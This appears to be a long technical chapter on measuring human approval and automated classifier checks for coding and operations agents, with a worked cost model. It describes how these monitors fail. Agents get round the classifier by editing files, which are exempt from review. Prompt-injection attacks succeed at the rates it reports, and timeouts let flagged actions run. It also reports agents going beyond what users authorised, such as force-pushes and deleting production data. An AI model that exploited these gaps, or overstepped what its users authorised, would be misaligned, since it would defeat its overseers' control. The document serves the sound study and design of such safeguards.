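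Without the authorised deletion scenario, a check that blocked every deletion would pass. The two deletion scenarios use almost the same command and differ mainly in what the user authorised, so a simple list of forbidden commands can't pass both. All three scenarios test the same component, so the team can see how any change to it affects safety, latency and usefulness together.

The routine task needs a time limit for the whole task as well as one for each command, because small delays add up. Few people would mind a single one-second check, but over 40 commands it adds 40 seconds. The whole-task limit also covers the 5% of commands that the per-command limit doesn't apply to. If 38 commands take a full second each, the other two can take at most seven seconds in total.

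The target miss rate also determines how much testing the team needs. A check that missed 1% of dangerous commands would still catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The check therefore has to catch about 300 independent test commands without a miss for the team to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. Fifty tests without a miss only show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below about 6%. A team that can't produce 300 realistic cases should set a weaker target that it can test.

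A percentage is also useful only if somebody knows the total. Luna's developers can test whether it filters 99% of sensitive data only on examples in which people have already marked every sensitive item. In live use, nobody knows how many items the filter missed. Rates also treat all failures alike, so deleting an abandoned branch counts the same as deleting the only copy of a month's work. It is better to write a separate scenario with a stricter measure for the worst cases than to average them with the rest.

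### Ranking safety against unattended work

An evaluation of Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French AI company Mistral, shows that good scenarios can still leave the main question open. The published evaluation, *Vibe Architecture*, follows ATAM's format, but no stakeholders took part. The software architecture specialist Ralf D. Müller describes how he produced it in *From Legacy Code to Spec*. Müller, who doesn't work on Vibe and had never read its code, had an AI coding tool reconstruct the documentation from about 43,000 lines of Python, then used a further prompt to generate the evaluation. He acknowledges that a language model can't run a stakeholder workshop. An inspection of the reconstructed documents found 21 defects, five of them major.

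Only one of the evaluation's eleven scenarios has the top grade for both importance and risk. In this scenario, the agent issues a destructive command during an unattended run, such as an automated software build. Vibe normally asked for approval before it ran risky commands, but in unattended mode it approved them all automatically, which disabled the main safeguard. Lists of allowed and forbidden commands still applied, but by default they didn't forbid destructive commands that needed no administrator rights. The scenario's response measure is "undefined" because the documentation didn't give the share of destructive commands that the lists would block.

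When a user is at the keyboard and lets Vibe edit files freely, a team could easily test whether Vibe applies edits without a prompt and asks about every shell command that would change something. This test only counts prompts, so it doesn't show whether anyone reads them.

The evaluation couldn't determine whether Vibe's unattended mode was acceptable, because neither the code nor its documentation ranked safety against getting work done unattended. The tool provisionally put safety first, partly because Vibe's description lists "Safety first" as a feature. But the unattended mode gives up human approval for throughput, which suggests the opposite ranking. The evaluation treats the missing ranking as the main risk because it affects all the other judgements. It concludes that settling the ranking and two other open questions, about the threats Vibe faces and whether its folder boundary is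 a firm guarantee, would be worth more than any change to the code.

Nobody asked Mistral, so the company may have had a ranking that it never wrote into the code. An experiment in *Socratic Code Theory Recovery* had the same limit. The experimenters deleted a project's thorough documentation and had a language model reconstruct it from the code. The model recovered functional requirements but not the stakeholders' concerns, the performance budgets or the priorities among quality goals.

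Mistral has since changed the behaviour behind the evaluation's main finding. According to NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.11.1*, a copy of the release notes from late May 2026, unattended mode no longer approves tool calls by default. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* explains that Vibe now denies any unattended call that needs approval. An operator can still have it approve everything, which Mistral recommends only in a sandbox. The new default puts safety first, but an unattended task may fail if it needs a command that nobody is there to approve.

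The default for file edits moved in the opposite direction. In the project description Mistral published with the software in mid-2026, the standard profile required approval before tool use. By late November, Mistral's *Agents* listed a different default profile, which automatically approves edits in the working folder, including during unattended runs. Anyone who had evaluated Vibe's defaults in early May would have had to revise the scenarios for both unattended commands and file edits by the end of the year. It therefore helps to record the software version and approval mode in a scenario's environment.

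Grades alone don't produce the ranking that the Vibe evaluation lacked. For the three branch scenarios, a team might grade the mistaken deletion high for both importance and difficulty, the routine work high for importance and medium for difficulty, and the authorised deletion medium for importance and high for difficulty. These grades show what to analyse first, but not which target to relax if the team can't meet all three. Luna's priorities have the same limitation, because four of its seven scenarios are rated "high".

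The team can present the conflict to the product owner as a concrete choice, such as whether to accept one more mistaken deletion per thousand unattended runs if fifty more of those runs would finish. If the owner won't accept any increase, that also settles the ranking. If the owner can't answer, the team should record that as a risk, as the Vibe evaluation did.

### Who should attend

The product owner has to take part, because somebody must have the authority to rank the scenarios and accept the remaining risk. The team also needs users who deal with the approval prompts, people who run the agent unattended, and security staff. People who handle complaints or incidents are especially useful, since they know what has already gone wrong.

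Most of these people use, build or run the agent, but its mistakes can also harm others, who are easy to forget. In the branch case, the person who loses work may be a colleague who has never used the agent. *Vibe*, the reconstructed architecture document, lists interactive developers, people who write scripts, editor integrators and the product owner as stakeholders, but nobody who represents people whose files or servers the agent might damage.

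Luna's evaluation has a similar gap. Lu and colleagues mention software architects, developers and product managers as participants, but not tax professionals, who appear in six of the seven scenarios. The tax professionals' clients, who might have to pay a penalty after bad advice, appear in neither the scenarios nor the list of participants. In the contestability scenario, a tax professional can challenge a recommendation, but a client can't.

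The Luna analysts had guidance that could have prevented this. They worked from Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the Department of Industry sets out in *The 10 guardrails*. One guardrail calls for a way for people affected by an AI system to contest its use or outcomes, even if they don't use it themselves. The analysts included this guardrail but applied it only to tax professionals. They selected seven of the ten and omitted accountability, risk management and engagement with stakeholders "with a focus on safety". Some of these duties belong to the whole organisation and may not fit an architecture review, but the guardrail on stakeholders also applies to individual systems. Under it, the organisation should identify where a system interacts with people, processes their data or influences decisions about them, and assess whether each of these could cause harm.

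A team can choose whom to invite in a similar way. For each action the agent can take, the team asks whose work, data or money it could affect, including people who have never heard of the agent. Luna's developers can't invite every taxpayer, but they could invite someone who advises taxpayers or handles their complaints. For a coding agent, a colleague from another team that uses the same server would be enough. The department recommends involving such people as early as possible and giving them the skills and tools to contribute meaningfully.

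People who would bear the harm don't need to understand the architecture to write scenarios. Somebody who has lost a week's work can describe what happened and what should have happened instead, and the engineers can identify the affected part of the system. Voting is a bigger obstacle, because one outsider among a dozen engineers will lose most votes. The team could reserve a few places on the list for these people's scenarios and analyse them whatever the vote. Users and owners benefit when a check gets faster or is removed, but a colleague who loses a branch gets nothing in return.

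## Measuring what oversight catches and what it costs

The branch scenarios set example targets for misses, false blocks and delay. A team needs measurements of real checks to know whether any design could meet all three. AI companies and outside researchers published many such measurements in 2026, and the results depend heavily on which actions they tested.

### What to measure

A miss rate applies only to a particular set of actions. If a check reviews shell commands but not file edits, it can have a low miss rate while the agent does the same damage by editing files. A team therefore also has to count the harmful actions that the check never reviews.

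Instructions that get past a check don't always lead to harm either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, gave simulated household robots dangerous instructions, disguised so that the robots' models would accept them. Even with no check, only 48% led to harm. With a check called RoboGuard, 82% of the instructions passed without intervention, but only 24% ended in harm. Reporting only one of RoboGuard's two figures would be misleading.

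*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails for language models, measures added latency as the average response time with the check minus the average without it. It measures computing overhead as the extra graphics-processor memory the check needs. Recording the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of checks finish, also helps. Comparing the length of whole tasks can mislead, because a blocked task ends early. In the robot tests, one guardrail seemed to make the robot 4% faster for this reason.

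Human attention is harder to measure. Companies usually count how often the system stops for human approval, or how long it runs between stops. Neither figure shows whether the person reads the approval prompt. Testing that requires planting a dangerous command and seeing who approves it.

Evaluators can measure how much work a check prevents by running the same harmless tasks with and without it and counting how many the agent finishes. The false block rate doesn't measure this directly, because an agent may find another route after a false block or may fail the whole task.

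### Approval fatigue

Claude Code asked for approval by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were by then approving 97% of its permission prompts, compared with the 93% the company reported earlier that year. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but the rejections at least show that users don't approve everything they are shown.

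Plans are also easier to judge than raw commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper also analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

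*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the rest. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did for six of the seven action types.

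These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, they suggest that warning people about the dangers would probably not fix the problem. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more prompts without looking, so prompts may get the least scrutiny from the developers who delegate the most.

Treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust is also risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that users may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If so, a tool that learned from those approvals would keep approving actions as carelessly as the user did.

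Many users have done this themselves through their settings. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. So for a large share of users, the realistic alternative to an automatic check was very little checking.

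### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers read-only tools and actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule, and the second covers edits inside the project folder. Both are exempt from the classifier, which checks only the third tier. That tier covers everything else, including launching other agents.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

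At both stages the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving something, and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. When Anthropic added the explanations and output, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Of the combinations Anthropic tried, removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

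The company measured the first version on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks: 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Misses: 52 real overeager actions | Misses: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch any the filter missed. It therefore reduces false blocks but increases misses. Anthropic accepted more than double the miss rate on real overeager actions to cut false blocks by about 95%.

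The 17% figure is the most relevant to the branch case and the least certain. It comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out kinds of harm that nobody noticed. The 0.4% false block rate is based on far more data, 10,000 calls, but they came from the company's own staff. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of those calls were file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If many were, the false block rate among actions the classifier judged would be higher.

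In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A vague request to delete branches poses the same problem, so auto mode may not always block the deletion.

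### Auto mode against human reviewers

In the August post, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded each answer. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, so a second check by people reviewing this way would have added little.

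The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The experiment was large, and the testers didn't know what it was measuring. However, Anthropic commissioned it to support a decision about its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People may read more carefully when their own database is at risk than when they are paid to finish a task in a test environment. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for a careful engineer. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during sessions, since the stakes were presumably just as low at the start. The 89% may also overstate auto mode's performance, because a clearly dangerous command placed in an unrelated task is easier to recognise than an overeager step towards something the user asked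 for. Anthropic gives no false block rate for either side of this comparison.

Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

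These rates cover only flagged sessions and may differ greatly from the rates among all sessions. Users also choose their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), one of Anthropic's customer accounts, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the work where serious harm is possible, and they could show a higher rate of harm even if manual review caught more. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't separate the effect of auto mode's check from differences in the work people do in each mode.

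Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs and the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still started in manual mode.

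The effect on users' attention seems large. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic says auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but people who adopt auto mode may already have been heavier users.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice can be consistent with the 13.6% catch rate, because the experiment measured people clicking through a long series of mostly harmless prompts. An engineer who deliberately checks five commands before a database change is doing a quite different task, and none of these studies measured how much that engineer catches.

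### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for system administration work in which the goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason was that 37% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the usual command for a clean-up wasn't available, the agent often edited the relevant files directly to get the same result. The classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did review, and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

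Ji and colleagues say these figures reflect a different workload and do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. That is fair, since they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and most real requests are probably clearer. They also tested the early 2026 version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, but the August post gives no new miss rate for the 52 overeager actions. A team whose users write vague requests should still expect results between the two figures and test its own cases.

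A different weakness appears when the danger lies in the files or tools a command runs, rather than in the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes files left over from building a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of the paper's examples that includes the source code. The paper tests 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file, each paired with a safe task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the tool in 3.9% of both the dangerous and the safe tasks, so it failed to distinguish between them, and 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

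Their own system, CAPER, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives an approving model a short report of what changed, and then keeps the result or rolls it back. When they replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code with CAPER, harm on these tasks fell from 63% to 7%, and CAPER blocked 2% of the safe twins. When they tested the approving model outside Claude Code and without the report, it blocked 62% of the safe twins, and 18% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

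Making a check stricter or more lenient only exchanges misses for false blocks, as Anthropic did between its two stages, but giving the check better information can reduce both. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the team that developed CAPER also built the test that suits it best, and ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's. The gain was smaller but still clear on SABER, another team's benchmark with 682 usable tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a request does damage. There, replacing the classifier with CAPER reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

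*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent could do beyond what its task needs. It recorded which unnecessary tool calls each of five defences would allow on 97 harmless tasks, such as updating a rent payment, and gave more weight to the most harmful calls. By this weighted measure, auto mode allowed 30% of the unnecessary calls and the other four defences allowed between 8% and 13%. But auto mode lowered the share of tasks finished by only 3.4 percentage points, while a defence called AC4A lowered it by 35 to 46 points, depending on the model that made its decisions.

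Progent's results suggest that oversight doesn't have to be as lenient as auto mode to let agents finish their tasks. Progent writes a policy for each task and narrows it as the work proceeds. With the stronger of two models making the decisions, it allowed about 10% of the unnecessary privilege and didn't reduce the number of tasks finished. The tasks used a fixed set of tools, such as one for sending money, so it isn't clear that Progent would do as well with a coding agent that can run any shell command.

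### Sandboxing and Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. By default it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access and must ask before it does anything outside these limits. Since April 2026 users have been able to hand those requests to Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or refuses them. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, stresses that this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox.

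*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how auto-review reduces interruptions, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have required an interruption for all 720. OpenAI estimates that auto-review generally reduces interruptions by a factor of roughly 200.

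The sandbox removes the need to review 93% of actions, but it also determines which actions reach the reviewer. With the default settings, a request to delete a remote branch would go to Auto-review because it needs the network, but a request to delete a file in the working folder would not, even if it was the user's only copy. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests happen inside the workspace, where Auto-review would not check them.

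Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Its 9.7% miss rate and auto mode's 17% can't show which check is better, because OpenAI wrote its cases artificially and Anthropic collected its 52 from real sessions. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample that users had approved. If those users were right, the false block rate was about 0.9%. But some of the refusals may have been right, since OpenAI names reviewer fatigue as one of its reasons for building Auto-review, which makes the users' approvals a doubtful standard of correctness.

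Anthropic commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to test both products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. The test is therefore better evidence of the Claude models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the Claude result. Outside researchers have reported successful attacks on auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes one from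 August.

Trębacz and colleagues say that their own testers misled Auto-review, OpenAI's check, into approving commands, and that they don't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. A sandbox can give firmer guarantees for the actions it covers, if it is configured correctly.

### Delay, computing cost and finished work

Neither company has published how many seconds its check adds. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says only that the mode may have a small impact on cost and latency. OpenAI monitors the latency that Auto-review adds but gives no figure. These missing figures are the largest gap in the evidence on both products for weighing safety against latency.

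Wu, Chen and colleagues did time several other checks. The table shows their results on SABER, all with the same model as the agent:

| Check | How it decides | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely | Median delay per approval | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every command runs | 19.7% | 57.4% | None | None |
| CARE | Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 47.9% | Almost 0 | 0.01 s |
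| Qwen3Guard | Safety model with fixed categories | 16.0% | 52.1% | 0.31 s | 0.44 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Safety model with a written policy | 18.6% | 53.1% | 0.64 s | 1.33 s |
| TS-Guard | Safety model that also reads the history | 18.8% | 44.7% | 3.89 s | 5.98 s |
| Auto mode | Allow rules and a two-stage classifier | 14.8% | 44.0% | Not given | Not given |
| CAPER | Model with a report of the command's effects | 6.7% | 48.6% | 3.22 s | 6.39 s |

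Slower checks were not reliably safer. TS-Guard took almost four seconds per approval and prevented almost no harm, while CARE's rules took almost no time and did about as well as auto mode. CAPER was the clear exception, and its sandbox adds about half a second more to each command it allows. With around ten approvals per task, a user would wait roughly half a minute longer. Every check reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely, usually because the agent declined more tasks or stopped to ask. The comparison with auto mode is less exact than the others because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the rest ran in a simpler test program.

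The approving model can also cost more than the agent. CAPER's approver cost 1.35 cents per task, while the agent cost about half a cent. The researchers estimated that auto mode's classifier would cost at most 5.5 cents, ignoring savings from reusing earlier computation. Their agent was a cheap model, so the check would make up a smaller share of the total cost if the agent were more expensive. Anthropic no longer charges users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier, though running it still costs money.

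The household robot results show how judging a guardrail by safety alone can mislead a team. RoboSafe, the strongest guardrail, reduced the share of attacks that led to harm from 48% to 6%. But it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 65% to 11%. Tasks took 4.45 times as long, partly because RoboSafe used a language model to reason about every movement, which added 23 seconds per task. AgentSpec, which only compares actions with fixed rules, added practically no delay and left the completion rate almost unchanged, but 36% of attacks still led to harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by the average of five scores, which puts RoboSafe last. A team whose robot could start a fire might reasonably give safety more weight.

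Some of the delay may be avoidable. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a safety model to reason in internal numerical states instead of text. It was as accurate as a model that reasons in text and 12.9 times faster. However, they tested it on harmful prompts and answers, and an agent's commands may be harder to judge.

Results for the same check can also differ greatly between benchmarks. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports that TS-Guard raised the safety rate on 48 unsafe cases from 19% with no defence to 67%, with only a small loss of usefulness, but TS-Guard made almost no difference on SABER. A published ranking can therefore, at best, help a team decide which checks to try on its own scenarios.

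The agent's model can affect the rate of harm more than the check does. Wu, Chen and colleagues recorded harm in 19.7% of SABER tasks when GLM-5.3-Flash acted without approval, and in 52.7% when the older DeepSeek-V3.2 did. None of the checks they added to GLM-5.3-Flash changed the rate by nearly as much. A team therefore has to measure a check again when it switches models.

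## A worked example: finding the sensitivity and tradeoff points

Suppose a company runs a mostly unattended operations agent that restarts services, cancels stuck jobs, clears out old files and branches, and emails customers about outages. The company wants to copy the two-stage check from Claude Code's auto mode, in which a fast filter flags suspicious actions and a slower reasoning check releases the ones it judges harmless. Its engineers ask whether they need the second stage, because the filter alone is quicker and misses less. All the numbers in this table except the error rates are invented.

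| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked per day | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Share of these that are dangerous (p) | 1 in 1,000 | Assumption |
| Filter alone | 8.5% false blocks, 6.6% misses | Anthropic's tests of auto mode |
| Both stages | 0.4% false blocks, 17% misses | The same tests |
| Time for the filter | 0.3 seconds | Assumption |
| Time for the reasoning check | 4 seconds | Assumption |
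| Attention a person gives each approval | 5 seconds | Assumption |

Both timings are guesses, though four seconds is close to what TS-Guard and CAPER took per approval. The error rates come mostly from coding work at Anthropic, and applying them to an operations agent is a further assumption.

### Whether to add the second stage

On an average day the agent attempts 10 dangerous actions and 9,990 harmless ones. The filter alone wrongly blocks about 849 harmless actions and misses 0.66 dangerous ones, or roughly two every three days. With both stages, the false blocks fall to about 40 and the misses rise to 1.7. The second stage therefore avoids about 809 false blocks a day and adds 1.04 misses, or about 778 false blocks avoided for each extra miss.

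To turn this into a rule, let C be the cost of one miss, counted in false blocks. Out of N actions, the second stage saves N(1 − p)Δf false blocks and adds NpΔm misses, where Δf is the fall in the false block rate and Δm is the rise in the miss rate. The saving exceeds the added cost only if

C < (Δf / Δm) × (1 − p) / p

Here Δf is 8.1 percentage points and Δm is 10.4, so the first factor is about 0.78. The second factor, the number of harmless actions for every dangerous one, is 999. N cancels, so the rule is the same however many actions the agent takes.

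The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous share | Filter alone, per day | Both stages, per day | Add the second stage if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 842 false blocks, 6.6 misses | 40 false blocks, 17 misses | about 77 false blocks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 849 false blocks, 0.66 misses | 40 false blocks, 1.7 misses | about 778 false blocks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 850 false blocks, 0.07 misses | 40 false blocks, 0.17 misses | about 7,800 false blocks |

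The check is equally accurate in every row. If a miss does as much harm as 500 false blocks, a company whose agent receives vague requests and goes wrong once in 100 actions should use the filter alone, while one whose agent goes wrong once in 1,000 should use both stages.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit. Compared with no check, the two stages prevent 8.3 misses a day but cause 40 false blocks, so they are worth having once a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false block. At 1 in 1,000, then, the company should use both stages if a miss is between 5 and 778 times as bad as a false block, and the filter alone if it is worse than that.

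These numbers are easier to judge in working time, although whether anyone should put such a value on a miss is a separate question. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent reconsiders and finds another route. If each retry takes a minute, 778 false blocks add up to about 13 hours. Wrongly deleting a branch that holds a week of somebody's work loses more time than that, which favours the filter alone. If each false block instead stalls an overnight job for half an hour, the total rises to 389 hours and the second stage looks much better.

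False blocks can also require a person to step in. If the operations agent followed auto mode's limit of 20 blocks and ran as one long session, the filter alone would trigger more than 40 pauses a day, compared with about two with both stages. When an unattended agent reached the limit and had nobody to ask, auto mode's first version ended the run. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. The limit therefore no longer stops an unattended agent that keeps trying.

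### What the check does to waiting times

Every action waits 0.3 seconds for the filter. The filter flags 8.5% of the harmless actions and 93.4% of the dangerous ones, or about 8.6% of all actions. Flagged actions wait another four seconds, so the mean delay is 0.3 + 0.086 × 4, or about 0.64 seconds.

If a person approved every action instead, at five seconds each, the company would need almost 14 hours of review a day, or nearly two full-time employees. If those employees did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, they would let through between eight and nine of the ten dangerous actions each day.

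The 95th-percentile delay is 4.3 seconds, well above the mean, because 8.6% of actions wait that long. The routine-work scenario for the coding agent allowed checks to add at most one second to 95% of commands and at most 45 seconds to a task of 40 commands. The two-stage check would fail the first limit, because only 91.5% of harmless commands clear the filter, but would usually meet the second. A task would wait about 26 seconds on average, and would exceed 45 seconds only if at least nine commands were flagged. If flags fell at random, that would happen in fewer than one task in 100.

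To meet the limit for single commands, the company could find a reasoning model that answers within 0.7 seconds, or loosen the filter until it flags at most 5% of harmless commands. A looser filter would presumably miss more of the dangerous commands, and the second stage can't catch those.

The second stage adds 57 minutes of waiting over the whole day but avoids 809 false blocks. It saves time overall if a false block delays work by more than about four seconds on average, which it almost certainly does. Compared with the filter alone, the two-stage design slows some commands and is less safe, but it gets the day's work done sooner.

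### When the check gives no answer

A check that runs on a remote server will sometimes be overloaded or too slow, and the company has to decide what happens to the action then. Suppose a share t of checks time out and the agent goes ahead anyway. The check already misses a share m of dangerous actions, and now a share t of the remaining 1 − m gets through as well. The miss rate becomes

m + t(1 − m)

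With m at 17% and t at 5%, this is 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.83, or about 21%. Misses rise from 1.7 to 2.1 a day, although nobody has changed the classifier or its rules. An engineer who shortens the time limit to make the agent more responsive could easily cause this without realising that the time limit is a safety setting.

At least one real product, Microsoft Copilot Studio, lets an agent run a tool by default if an outside security check doesn't answer within one second. Companies can connect such a check to their agents in addition to the product's own protections, though the feature is still documented as a preview. Administrators can choose to block the tool when the check is late, but Microsoft's instructions for developers of these checks mention only that a late reply counts as "allow".

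The invented company's check would block nothing under this default. The filter answers in 0.3 seconds, so the actions it passes run as usual. The actions it flags need another four seconds, so they time out and run too. Monitoring would show that 8.6% of checks had timed out, and putting that figure into the formula gives a miss rate of about 24%, when the real rate is 100%. The formula only works if t is the timeout rate among the dangerous actions that the check would otherwise have stopped, so the company has to measure timeouts on those. It could also have the check return the filter's verdict whenever the reasoning isn't finished in time. This would give the filter's error rates, 8.5% false blocks and 6.6% misses.

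Claude Code takes the opposite approach. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, auto mode doesn't approve an action when its classifier is overloaded or returns unreadable output, though exempt actions still run. If 5% of the operations agent's checks timed out, refusing after every timeout would raise false blocks from 40 to about 537 a day. Compared with going ahead, it would prevent half a miss a day and add about 500 false blocks. Refusing therefore breaks even when a miss is 999 times as bad as a false block. This ratio is exactly (1 − p)/p because a random timeout carries no information about whether the action is dangerous.

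Retrying makes refusal much less disruptive. Claude usually retries by itself after a few seconds, and if timeouts were independent, only 0.25% of actions would time out twice. The real share would be higher because overload tends to last longer than a few seconds. The agent also needs to know why it was stopped, or it might abandon a good approach because a server was busy. OpenAI's Auto-review reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe.

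The formula also covers actions that skip the check if t is replaced by e, the share of all dangerous actions that are exempt. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 dangerous actions, according to Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it reviewed, so it must have reviewed about 91. The other 51, or 36%, skipped it. The formula gives 0.703 + 0.36 × 0.297, or about 0.81, which matches the 81% that the study reported.

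If the same 36% applied to the operations agent, its miss rate over all dangerous actions would be about 47%, not 17%. Adding 5% timeouts brings it to about 50%. The share caught is (1 − m)(1 − t)(1 − e). Cutting the classifier's miss rate from 17% to 10% would raise the share caught from 50% to 55%, while halving the exempt share would raise it to 65%, so the company would do better to look at its exemptions before it tunes the classifier.

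### Making irreversible actions wait for a person

The company might require a person to approve any action it can't undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that about 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, the operations agent would need 80 approvals a day, which would take someone 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. If each request also waits ten minutes for review, the mean delay over all actions rises from 0.64 to about 5.4 seconds, even though more than 99% of actions are as fast as before.

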